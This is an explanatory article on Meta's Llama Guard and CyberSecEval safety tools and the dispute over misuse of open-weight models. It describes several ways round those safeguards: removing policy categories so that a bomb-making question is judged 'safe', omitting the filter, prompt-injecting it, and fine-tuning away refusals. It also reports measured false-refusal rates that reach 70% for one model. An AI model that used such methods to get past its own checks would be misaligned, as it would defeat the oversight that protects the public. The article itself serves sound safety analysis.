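# Llama Guard and Purple Llama: Meta's safety tools and the dispute over misuse of open-weight models

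## What Meta released in December 2023, and the argument for it

Purple Llama is a collection of free safety tools for people who build software on large language models. Meta launched it on 7 December 2023 with two components, Llama Guard and CyberSecEval. Llama Guard is a separate model that reads a user's messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers, and labels each as safe or unsafe. CyberSecEval is a benchmark that measures how often a model writes insecure code and how often it helps with a cyberattack. Meta offered both to developers who build on open models, which anyone can download and run, such as its own Llama family.

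A company that gives a model away like this loses most of its control over how people use it. Critics therefore doubt that tools for well-meaning developers can do much about people who mean harm. The dispute is still current because Meta released another open model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

### What it means to download a model

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces from a given prompt. Training sets these numbers. Llama 2, Meta's current model when it released Purple Llama, came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the smallest is a file of about 14 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A model is called open-weight if its developer publishes its weights.

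Anyone who has the file can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. A program runs the examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), a handbook for developers, suggests fine-tuning Llama to summarise documents or to judge whether a review is positive. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than training a model from nothing. The same procedure can train a model either to refuse a request or to comply with it.

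When a company keeps the weights and sells access, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, every prompt passes through its servers, so it can look for abuse, close an account, patch a weakness or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report, because people run the model on their own or rented hardware. The developer sees no prompts and has no account to close. It can delete the file from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. In summaries published by the UK government (2023), the chairs of Britain's AI Safety Summit said it was impossible to withdraw an open model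 with dangerous capabilities after release. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 still described misuse of open-weight models as harder to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD (2026), a sustainable-development institute.

The contrast has limits, because users also trick hosted models into answering harmful requests, and some have fine-tuned away their safeguards through the hosting company's own interface. NTIA added that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown requests work. Private use is hard to monitor, but a hospital or bank wants that privacy when it cannot send its data to an outside firm.

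### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

Meta first ran into the problem with LLaMA, the original model in the family, which it offered in February 2023 only to researchers it had approved. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent. On 6 June the leaders of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

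In their U.S. Senate letter (2023), the senators complained that Meta had done little to make LLaMA refuse any requests. They gave the example of asking for a note from someone pretending to be the reader's son and requesting money, which ChatGPT declined to write and LLaMA wrote. They also objected to the release itself, arguing that a company can adapt a centralised model when abuse appears, whereas an open one "will always be available to bad actors". They did not oppose openness in general, and granted that it lets outsiders find vulnerabilities and keeps a few firms from dominating the field. They asked what Meta had done to track misuse of LLaMA, and whether it had considered offering the model as a hosted service instead. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, beyond reaffirming a commitment to open science.

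Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2, this time intentionally making the weights public, free for research and most commercial use. Meta (2023) wrote that it believed the open approach was "safer" because a generation of developers and researchers could stress-test the models and help fix the problems they found. That argument is fair for the next version of a model, but a flaw that outsiders find in Llama 2 stays in every copy already downloaded unless the holder chooses to replace it.

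In response to the complaint that LLaMA would write anything, Meta put the chat version of Llama 2 through safety training and published the *Responsible Use Guide* and a list of forbidden uses alongside it. Meta could not address the complaint about permanent availability without withholding the weights.

### Three safeguards, and who has to cooperate

Meta's approach relied on safety training for the model, an external filter and licence terms. These measures differ most in whose cooperation they need.

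Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Meta trained Llama 2's chat version on examples of safe answers and human judgements of which answer was better, and it paid outside testers to attack the result. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, so developers who use the chat version don't have to install anything to get it, but it can be lost if someone changes the weights. Meta also published base models that had not gone through the same safety training, and in the guide it only recommended that developers tune them before use. It also warned there that such safeguards "may be subverted" by what users type.

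An external filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model and what comes out. It depends on the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model, as a service for others or on their own machine. The deployer must install the filter, keep it running and act on its results. The main strength of filtering is that it doesn't need the cooperation of people who type prompts into the deployer's service. But a deployer with bad intentions can simply run the model without the filter.

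Licence terms depend on more people than either of these. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* and the attached use policy prohibit using the model for malware, fraud, spam or weapons development, among many other things. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaches the terms, and that person must then delete the model. The terms work only if users obey them, or if somebody notices a breach and Meta acts on it, possibly with a court's backing.

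It is doubtful that Meta would notice violations of its terms. It provided an email address for reporting them. Before the British summit, Meta (2023) described its safety practices under a series of headings, including one on monitoring for patterns of misuse after deployment. The entry under that heading only referred back to the previous answer, which listed ways for other people to report problems. *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, a critical Transformer article from November 2024, reported that Meta did not reply when asked how it enforces its terms, and that the writer found no public case of enforcement.

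It is also uncertain whether courts would enforce these licences. They rest on copyright, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal analysis, argues that copyright probably does not cover model weights. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) treats the question as open but expects private companies to comply anyway, because breaking the terms carries legal risk. That seems right, and it suggests that a licence deters firms with something to lose far more than it deters an anonymous fraudster. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 open models carry permissive licences, which generally set no limits on use, and 17.8% carry custom licences with a use policy like Meta's.

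### The launch

By the autumn of 2023 Meta had supplied the safety training and the licence, but it had only recommended filters. In the guide it advised developers to screen inputs and outputs. It explained that a list of banned phrases is easy to make but crude, since the same word can be sexual in one setting and medical in another. A classifier, a model trained to judge meaning, works better but is harder to build. Meta pointed developers to other suppliers, including Microsoft, for ready-made ones. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023), a think-tank commentary sympathetic to open models, observed that Meta was placing "a huge amount of trust on downstream developers" and giving them rather vague instructions.

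Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) repeated the company's advice to check everything that enters and leaves a model, and supplied the missing classifier, Llama Guard, for the job. Meta intended developers to adapt it to their own rules. In a note the next day, the programmer Simon Willison described it as a fine-tuned version of the smallest Llama 2 model and in effect an open alternative to OpenAI's moderation service for developers.

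Meta believed CyberSecEval was the first industry-wide set of cybersecurity tests for language models. It based the tests on public standards, including CWE, a catalogue of common software flaws, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use. Meta reported that early results showed meaningful risks in the code that models recommend and in their compliance with malicious requests.

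The name Purple Llama comes from security practice, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. Purple teaming combines the two roles, and Meta argued that generative AI needs both.

Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, the newsroom version of the announcement, lists twenty partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon's AWS, Nvidia, IBM, Hugging Face and the newly formed AI Alliance. Many had already backed Llama 2. The two posts mention looking forward to working together but mostly don't explain what the partners had agreed to do. The most specific detail is that Meta had worked with Papers With Code and HELM, two projects that compare models, to add the new tests to their benchmarks.

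Meta also promised permissive licences for research and commercial use. The benchmark had one: Meta's *Purple Llama* lists it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Llama Guard came under the Llama 2 licence, which bans certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. It also forbids using Llama material or its output to improve any language model outside the Llama 2 family. Read literally, that would stop a developer from training a rival model on Llama Guard's verdicts, an odd restriction on a tool that Meta hoped would become a shared standard.

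### The argument in steps

Neither launch post contains an argument set out as such. Assembled from the posts and the documents around them, it runs roughly like this:

1. Most harm from open models comes through products that developers build on them. (Readers supply this.)
2. Those developers lack good safety tools. (Meta stated this, in softer words.)
3. If good tools are free and shared, developers will adopt and improve them. (Meta stated this as a hope.)
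4. So open release can go together with less misuse. (Readers supply this too.)

The shortage of tools is the best supported of these claims. Meta wrote of wanting to "level the playing field" for developers, and Joseph Spisak, who directed its generative AI products, said in Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023) that there was "no real ground truth" for evaluating these models. Meta's own guide shows that filters did exist, but developers had less choice if they wanted one they could download, inspect and retrain. Willison (2023), in *Announcing Purple Llama*, thought the package missed the most pressing need, a defence against prompt injection, in which text that an application passes to a model (such as a web page or email) carries hidden instructions that the model follows. Willison guessed that Meta, like everyone else, did not know how to fix it.

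At launch there was little evidence of how widely the tools would be adopted. Meta cited more than 100 million downloads of Llama models, which shows how large the audience was but not how many of those people would run a second model to moderate the first.

The argument depends most on the claim about where harm comes from, which Meta did not make. Its posts address developers and concern the failures of an honest business, such as a chatbot that produces something vile or a coding assistant that recommends insecure code. In the guide, Meta acknowledged that people were already misusing generative AI to create illegal content, and that this might increase as the tools became more accessible. The senators had worried about spammers and criminals, who can run the model themselves. If they cause much of the harm, the rest of the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that products built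 on open models will be safer with these tools than without them. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but it would not address misuse by spammers and criminals.

Meta's researchers wrote in *Llama 2* (2023), their paper on the model, that open release, "when done safely", would be a net benefit to society. This is a more modest conclusion than readers tend to draw, because a release can increase misuse and still be a net benefit if the good it does outweighs the harm.

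Meta makes one direct claim about adversaries in the launch posts, that the cybersecurity tools will make models less helpful to them. A benchmark can do this only indirectly. If a developer runs the tests, finds that the model complies with too many malicious requests and trains it to refuse more of them, an attacker who uses the released model without modifying it gets less help.

Critics make two objections, both of which appear in Transformer's article. The first is that a malicious deployer can run the model without Llama Guard. The second is that anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

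## How Llama Guard filters a conversation, and what happens when it is left out

A malicious deployer can leave Llama Guard out. How much this matters depends on how well the filter works for deployers who use it, and on how much of the harm passes through their services.

### What the filter receives and returns

In 2023 developers could already use moderation tools made for online comments. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the Meta team's paper on the filter, lists four shortcomings of these tools. None distinguished between a user asking for something and a chatbot providing it. Each enforced one fixed policy. Developers could use the tools only through the supplier's interface, so they could not retrain them. The tools also relied on small models.

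Llama Guard is itself a language model and takes its instructions as ordinary text. For each check, the deployer's software assembles a prompt with four parts:

1. A policy, which is a numbered list of harm categories with a description of what is and isn't acceptable in each.
2. A task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
3. The conversation, which can be a single message or many turns.
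4. An output format: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

The 2023 policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Criminal planning covers crimes such as arson, kidnapping and theft that don't fit the other categories. Most of the rules forbid encouragement and practical help but allow discussion of the subject. The rule on self-harm is stricter. If someone expresses an intent to harm themselves, even a supportive answer counts as a violation unless it links to health resources.

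In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. When Llama Guard judges the user's message, it returns "safe" because asking how to buy a tiger breaks none of the rules. When it judges the chatbot's reply, it returns "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning. A deployer who checked only incoming messages would have let the advice through.

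The two checks need different prompts. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* instructs developers to leave the chatbot's answer out when they check the user's message, but to include both the message and the answer when they check the answer, because the message gives context. Llama Guard only returns a verdict, so the deployer's software has to act on it, for instance by withholding the answer.

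### How Meta trained and tested it

Meta started from the smallest version of Llama 2, which has 7 billion weights, to keep down the cost of running the filter. To get examples, the team took opening messages from Anthropic's published dataset on harmlessness and had an internal Llama model write new answers, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team labelled both the messages and the answers. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, and the team used three quarters for training and the rest for testing. Training took 500 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples, which amounted to about one pass through the data.

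The team wanted the filter to follow whatever policy the prompt contained, so that developers could write their own. In some training examples they deleted categories that the text did not violate, and in others they deleted the violated categories and changed the correct answer to "safe". After this training, the filter should label the advice to steal a tiger "safe" if the developer's policy has no rule on criminal planning.

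Inan and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. If four messages in ten are harmful and the filter flags five, three of them correctly, recall is 75% and precision is 60%. Llama Guard's score for a message is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as its first word, and the deployer sets the threshold score for flagging a message. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but usually flags more harmless ones. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the trade-off. A perfect filter has an area of 1. A filter that guesses at random has an area about equal to the share of harmful messages in the test, which was roughly 0.48 for Meta's prompts.

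| Filter | Meta's prompts | Meta's chatbot answers | OpenAI's moderation data | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

The high scores in the first two columns come from a test that used the same policy and labellers as Llama Guard's training data. The other two tools were at a disadvantage because their makers had designed them for different policies. OpenAI's tool, for example, has no category for guns and scored 0.035 on prompts about them. On OpenAI's own data, OpenAI's tool had the advantage and scored slightly higher than Llama Guard.

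ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 samples from real conversations between people and AI, is the fairest of these tests because none of the three tools had been trained on it. Llama Guard did best, but its score of 0.626 was far from perfect. Some results for single categories are also based on very little data. Meta's labelled set contained only 89 prompts about self-harm, so the quarter held back for testing would have had about 22.

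There is better evidence that developers can adapt the filter. When the team put OpenAI's categories into the prompt with a few examples of each, Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's data rose to 0.872, higher than the score of OpenAI's own tool. When they retrained it on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, it did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

The team admitted several limits. All the fine-tuning data was in English, and they did not claim that it covered their policy perfectly. The filter can misjudge subjects outside its training data. It may also be open to prompt injection, because the message under review sits in the same prompt as the instructions, and a user can word it to try to change the verdict. Anyone can also use Llama Guard as an ordinary chatbot, and it may then write unsafe text, since Meta gave it no safety training for chat. Outside testers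 found no risks from this use beyond those of the underlying Llama 2 model.

### Later versions

Meta released Llama Guard 2 in April 2024 with a broader set of categories. Llama Guard 3 followed in July. It handled eight languages, according to Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024). Meta later offered it in three sizes, one of which could judge images together with text.

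Llama Guard 4 came out in April 2025. It has 12 billion weights and accepts several images at once. Hugging Face (2025) noted that it runs on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Its policy has fourteen categories. Thirteen follow a list by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and include defamation, privacy and false information about elections. Meta added the fourteenth, which covers attacks on code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs.

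Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reproduces Meta's model card, which gives error rates for checks on chatbot answers. The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the filter flags. Changes are in percentage points.

| Material | Recall | False positive rate | Change in recall since version 3 | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | +4 | −3 |
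| Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | −2 | −1 |
| One image | 41% | 9% | +10 | 0 |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | +20 | −1 |

The newest version misses almost a third of harmful answers in English and more than half in the other languages. These figures are averages on Meta's own test set, which NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes only as "undisclosed". Meta said it left competitors out of the comparison because their tools follow different policies, but this problem applied equally to the 2023 comparisons. The card also warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims can require up-to-date factual knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems for deployers who are highly concerned about these areas.

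Meta has also added tools for attacks that a content filter isn't designed to catch. Prompt Guard, released in July 2024, is a much smaller model than Llama Guard and looks for prompt injection, the gap Willison had pointed out at the launch. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a later version that labels text "benign" or "malicious" without a policy. This version can process only 512 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, so developers have to split longer documents.

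LlamaFirewall, which Meta announced together with Llama Guard 4, combines several checks for AI agents, meaning models that take actions such as searching the web or running code. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, one part screens incoming text with Prompt Guard 2. Another uses a large Llama model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for, in case a malicious web page has diverted it. LlamaFirewall also checks the code the agent writes for security flaws.

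In August 2026 Meta still offered Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 on its developer site, alongside its newer Muse models. Sixteen months after releasing Llama Guard 4, Meta still describes it in its documentation as its latest safeguard model. This is good evidence that Meta still distributes the filter, but weaker evidence that anyone is improving it.

It is also unclear whether Meta sees Llama Guard as the filter for its newer models. The card for Muse Glimmer, Meta's open-weight model from August 2026, strongly recommends "additional guardrails" but doesn't name any (Hugging Face, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*). Meta tested the model with filters on prompts and answers, but the card doesn't identify those either.

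### What the error rates mean for a service

If a chatbot sent 10,000 messages in English and 100 of them were harmful, Llama Guard 4 would catch 69 of the harmful ones and miss 31, based on the rates on Meta's model card. It would also wrongly flag 11% of the 9,900 harmless messages, or 1,089. Only about 6% of the 1,158 flagged messages would be harmful.

The rates on a real service could be quite different, since Meta's test set may contain more borderline cases than everyday chat. But when harmful messages are rare, even a small error rate on the many harmless ones produces a lot of false alarms. A deployer who blocks everything the filter flags will annoy many customers, and one who reviews the flags by hand will read about seventeen messages for each harmful one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful messages through.

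Deployers can use the filter to check the user's message, the model's answer, or both. Checking the message stops a harmful request before the model processes it. Checking only the answer lets the model respond safely to a harmful request, and the filter blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking the message reduced violations more than checking the answer, but also led to more refusals overall. Checking both requires running the filter twice. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends doing so, and says that no single guardrail prevents every risk.

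All of this concerns messages that reach the filter. Across everyone who uses a model, the share of harmful requests that the filter stops is roughly

s × r

where s is the share of harmful requests that pass through a deployment with the filter on, and r is recall. The formula assumes that deployers block whatever the filter flags and that recall is the same everywhere. If every harmful request went through a filtered service, version 4 would stop 69% of them in English. If a fifth did, it would stop about 14%, and raising recall to 95% would only bring that to 19%. For someone running a private copy without the filter, s is zero, and no improvement in Llama Guard changes the result.

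Both numbers probably overstate the protection against determined people. They can reword a request until the filter misses it, which lowers r, or download the model instead of using the service, which lowers s. Running a downloaded model takes some skill and a suitable computer, so the filter may still stop people who lack either.

### The case against an optional filter

After Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama, an article in Transformer accused Meta of claiming control over its models that it did not have. Meta had boasted of building a "safety layer" into its system, but the article said this was an optional download that developers had to install themselves. It called Meta's safeguards "theatre" that gave the company political cover. The article did not oppose publishing weights as such, and accepted that the benefits might well outweigh the downsides.

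The article also acknowledged that people can trick hosted models such as ChatGPT, whose developers can at least respond with patches and bans. Meta can't make anyone install Llama Guard, even if it publishes a better version.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), who want open-weight models to be safer, reached a similar view of filters in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They wrote that external filters can be "very valuable" to release with an open-weight model, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. The paper sets out sixteen unsolved technical problems and excludes output filters, partly because it covers only safeguards that users cannot trivially switch off. They added that measures outside this scope may still be crucial.

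The instructions on Muse Glimmer's page start the model with a single command that includes no filter, so a user who follows them has nothing to disable. A deployer who does install Llama Guard can also remove rules from it. Hugging Face demonstrated this with the question of how to make a bomb. Under the full policy, Llama Guard 4 returned "unsafe" and the code for indiscriminate weapons. When that category and the two for violent and non-violent crimes were excluded, it returned "safe". Excluding categories is useful to a publisher of crime novels, but anyone else can do it too.

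### The reply that the tool serves honest deployers

In July 2024 Meta wrote that it wanted to help developers protect against "adversarial users" who try to exploit Llama. This assumes that the deployer is honest and the threat comes from the deployer's own users. Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on Llama and a customer tries to make it write a scam email. The customer can't switch off a filter on the bank's servers, and the bank can close the customer's account or install an updated filter when somebody finds a new trick. The bank has much the same powers over its users as OpenAI has over the users of ChatGPT.

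This is a good answer to the charge that the filter is only for show. It doesn't answer the complaint about private copies, and Meta's researchers sometimes wrote as if that problem would solve itself. The publication Transformer quoted their expectation that everyone who deployed Llama 3 would add guardrails as good practice, and called it wishful thinking. That criticism seems fair, because "everyone" would have to include people who want to use the model for fraud.

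Default settings could make the expectation more realistic for everyone else. In its July 2024 guide, Meta promised that implementations of Llama 3.1 would come with a default safety configuration that developers could adjust, and it built Llama Guard 3 into its reference implementations, sample systems that developers can copy. Many developers probably leave these defaults alone. But those who download only the weights don't get them, and even honest developers have a reason to turn off a filter that blocks too many harmless answers.

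Nobody appears to have published a count of how many deployers run Llama Guard or a similar filter. Meta can't easily produce one, and download figures, such as the 136,783 that Hugging Face recorded for one version of Muse Glimmer in a month, don't show whether a filter was running. Cloud companies that host open models could report how many of their customers use a filter, but that would not give a value for s, because s is a share of harmful requests rather than of deployers. The people who make those requests also have the most reason to avoid a filtered service.

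## How CyberSecEval measures refusals, and how fine-tuning undoes them

When someone runs a private copy of a model without a filter, the main remaining safeguard is the model's tendency to refuse. CyberSecEval measures this tendency for requests about cyberattacks and separately tests whether models write insecure code.

### The test for insecure code

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) builds this test around a program called the Insecure Code Detector, which scans code without running it. The detector uses 189 rules that cover 50 weaknesses from the CWE catalogue in eight programming languages. Meta's team first ran it on open-source software to find insecure code written by human programmers, then turned these examples into test questions. Some questions give the model the ten lines before the insecure one to continue. Others give it a plain-English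 request for similar code, which another model wrote from the original.

One question stops just before a call to strcpy, a C function that copies text into memory without checking that it fits. The detector flags the answer if the model also uses strcpy, and passes it if the model chooses a safer way to copy the text.

Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama (Meta's version of Llama 2 for programming) and OpenAI GPT families. On average, the models produced vulnerable code in 30% of the tests. Models that were better at programming tended to do worse, and the most capable Code Llama model passed only 75% of the time. The team suspected that a model that learns more from its training data also picks up more of the insecure coding practices in it.

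The 30% probably overstates the problem in everyday programming, because every question is based on code where a human had already made a mistake. But the detector also misses some insecure code. When the team labelled 50 answers per language by hand, the detector's precision was 96% and its recall 79%. If those rates held across the whole test, the true share of insecure answers would be about 36% (30% × 0.96 ÷ 0.79). *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, by Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, called Meta's work a useful contribution but found its key drawbacks in this part of the method.

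### The test for help with cyberattacks

For the other test, specialists in offensive security wrote sentence fragments by hand. Some introduce the speaker ("As a security analyst"), some make the request ("write code that"), and others name a technique from the ATT&CK catalogue, such as scanning a network for open services. The team combined the fragments in every possible way and had a Llama chat model rewrite the results to make them more varied. This produced 1,000 requests, 100 in each of ten categories of attack.

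The model under test answers each request three times. A simple program looks for the wording of a refusal. If it finds none, two other models from the Llama family assess the answer: one spells out what it would mean for an attack, and the other decides whether it would really help. The score is

cyberattack helpfulness = answers judged helpful to an attacker ÷ all answers

A model that gave 1,560 helpful answers out of 3,000 would score 52%, roughly the average for the seven models. Bhatt and colleagues reported that average as 53% in their introduction and conclusion but 52% in their results.

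They also read 465 answers themselves to check the automatic judge, which had a precision of 94% and a recall of 84%. The judge therefore missed more helpful answers than it wrongly counted as helpful, so the same correction as before would raise the average to about 58%.

A model can get a good, low score either by refusing or by being bad at programming, because an answer counts as helpful only if it contributes significantly to the task. The Code Llama models complied more often than the Llama 2 models. The team thought this was probably because they were better at coding, and possibly because they had received less safety training, but the score cannot separate these explanations.

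A refusal is also not always the right answer. The team wanted to test how models respond to openly malicious requests, but some of the fragments present the speaker as a researcher or ask for "a benign example", as an honest security tester could. The models helped most with ambiguous tasks, such as finding machines on a network, and least with tasks such as hiding on a computer after breaking into it.

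### Versions 2 to 4

Meta addressed the problem of ambiguous requests in April 2024 with *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which added a false refusal rate, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a model declines. The rate was below 15% for several models but 70% for one Code Llama model. A developer who looked only at the attack requests might have thought that model unusually safe, when it was also useless for much legitimate security work.

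Average compliance with the attack requests fell from 52% to 28% in this round. The team may be right that this reflects growing awareness of the problem in the industry, but the round included newer models, among them Llama 3 and Google's Gemini Pro, so the fall doesn't mean that any particular model became safer. The new version also tested whether models could exploit flaws in small programs, would misuse an attached code interpreter, and were vulnerable to prompt injection, which succeeded in 26% to 41% of attempts.

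*CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, July 2024) sorted eight risks into two groups. Four were risks to third parties: automated phishing, help for human hackers, attacks that a model carries out alone, and the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The other four were risks to application developers and their users: prompt injection, insecure code, malicious code run in an interpreter, and compliance with requests for help in an attack.

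The team counted helping an attacker as a risk to developers because it was concerned about "abuse of models hosted by benign providers", as in the case of the bank and its dishonest customer. It recommended Llama Guard 3, which cut violations on this test by about half when it checked both requests and answers, but also refused 10% of the borderline harmless requests. The team judged the overall risk with guardrails in place, so its assessment of the risks to developers depends on the expectation that all deployments will have them, which Transformer called wishful thinking.

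For some of the risks to third parties, the team instead measured what Llama 3 could do without refusals. They used versions without the usual safety behaviour to write phishing messages, and gave 62 Meta employees an unmoderated version of the largest model, which has 405 billion weights. Half of the volunteers were experts in offensive security. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking exercise with only a search engine, then an hour on another with the model as well. The novices completed 22% more stages with the model and the experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few people, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about the models people can download now.

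The fourth version moved further towards defence. Meta added AutoPatchBench, which measures how well an AI agent repairs security flaws. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) added tests of two daily tasks for a company's security staff, analysing malware and reasoning about reports on attackers. Meta also kept the older tests, and the UK AI Security Institute's adaptation for its own testing software, *CyberSecEval 4*, still includes the attack requests, the false refusal rate and the check for insecure code.

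*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed thirteen sets of malicious-code requests and described CyberSecEval as the longest-running series of cybersecurity tests for language models. It found that none of the sets came with a standard statistic on how far independent judges agree on what counts as a refusal. Meta's check of 465 answers compared its automatic judge with human readers, but it doesn't show how often those readers would have disagreed with one another.

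Young and Moody also warned against comparing refusal rates from different test sets. The average rate was about 29% in one set and 61% in another, but the models, requests and definitions all differed. They counted only part of CyberSecEval as a test of refusals, excluding the insecure-code test because it concerns accidental flaws in answers to honest requests. Writers on "code security" often treat insecure code and refusals as the same subject.

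### A score for a model that its holder can change

The insecure-code test can be very useful to honest programmers. Companies can use it to compare coding models before buying one, and model developers can use the results to improve the next version. Meta also turned the test's detector into Code Shield, a filter that blocks insecure suggestions as a model writes them. Honest programmers want safe code as much as Meta does, so they have no reason to interfere with the test or the filter.

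The score for attack requests applies to the model as Meta released it. This is good enough for a hosted service, where users can't change the weights. For open-weight models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal tests have "one key flaw", which is that they study the released version. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals cheaply. Many people don't have to do it themselves, since Casper and colleagues reported that others have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled.

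If Meta used the benchmark to reduce a model's compliance from 52% to 10%, that would hinder lazy or unskilled attackers, but it would not limit what the model will do after someone has modified it.

A better test would measure the model with its safeguards on and again with them off. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation FAR.AI score a model by multiplying the share of questions about dangerous biology it answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. They call the difference between the two scores, with and without safeguards, the safety gap. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 10% of the requests would score 0.07. If it complied with 90% once the safeguards were off, it would score 0.63, a gap of 0.56. A small model that answers only 30% correctly would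 have a gap of 0.24 with the same rates of compliance.

Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The gap widened with size because the larger models knew more. A refusal score is therefore most misleading for the most capable models, which people also worry about most.

OpenAI tested a modified model before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI explains that assessing an open release should include testing how a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but a version that Wallace and colleagues had trained to comply and to use its biological knowledge better scored above their baseline for human experts.

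OpenAI still judged that the modified model fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. It based this judgement on testing a version of the model that an attacker could make. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Building safeguards deeper into the weights

The technical reply is that refusals are a shallow safeguard and that developers could build more durable ones. Researchers have mainly tried training the finished model to resist later changes or keeping dangerous material out of its training data.

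Tamper-resistant training starts with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Some versions simulate the attack by repeatedly fine-tuning the model towards harmful behaviour, and adjust its weights so that this fine-tuning works less well. Another version, called circuit breaking, scrambles the patterns of numbers that form inside the model when it processes text about harmful subjects, and tries to preserve the other patterns. Related methods, known as unlearning, aim to remove particular knowledge from the model.

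Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues found that the best survive only several hundred steps under outside testing. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing such defences, also found that current ones largely fail under systematic stress testing. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, which would explain why the knowledge comes back so easily.

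Filtering the training data has done better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and others on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the flagged documents. In a milder one, a small classifier reviewed them in the last phase of training, and those it judged harmless were put back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

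The team tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the other choices, they did about as well as chance. They showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly wore away circuit breaking, so honest developers could remove that safeguard by accident. The same fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

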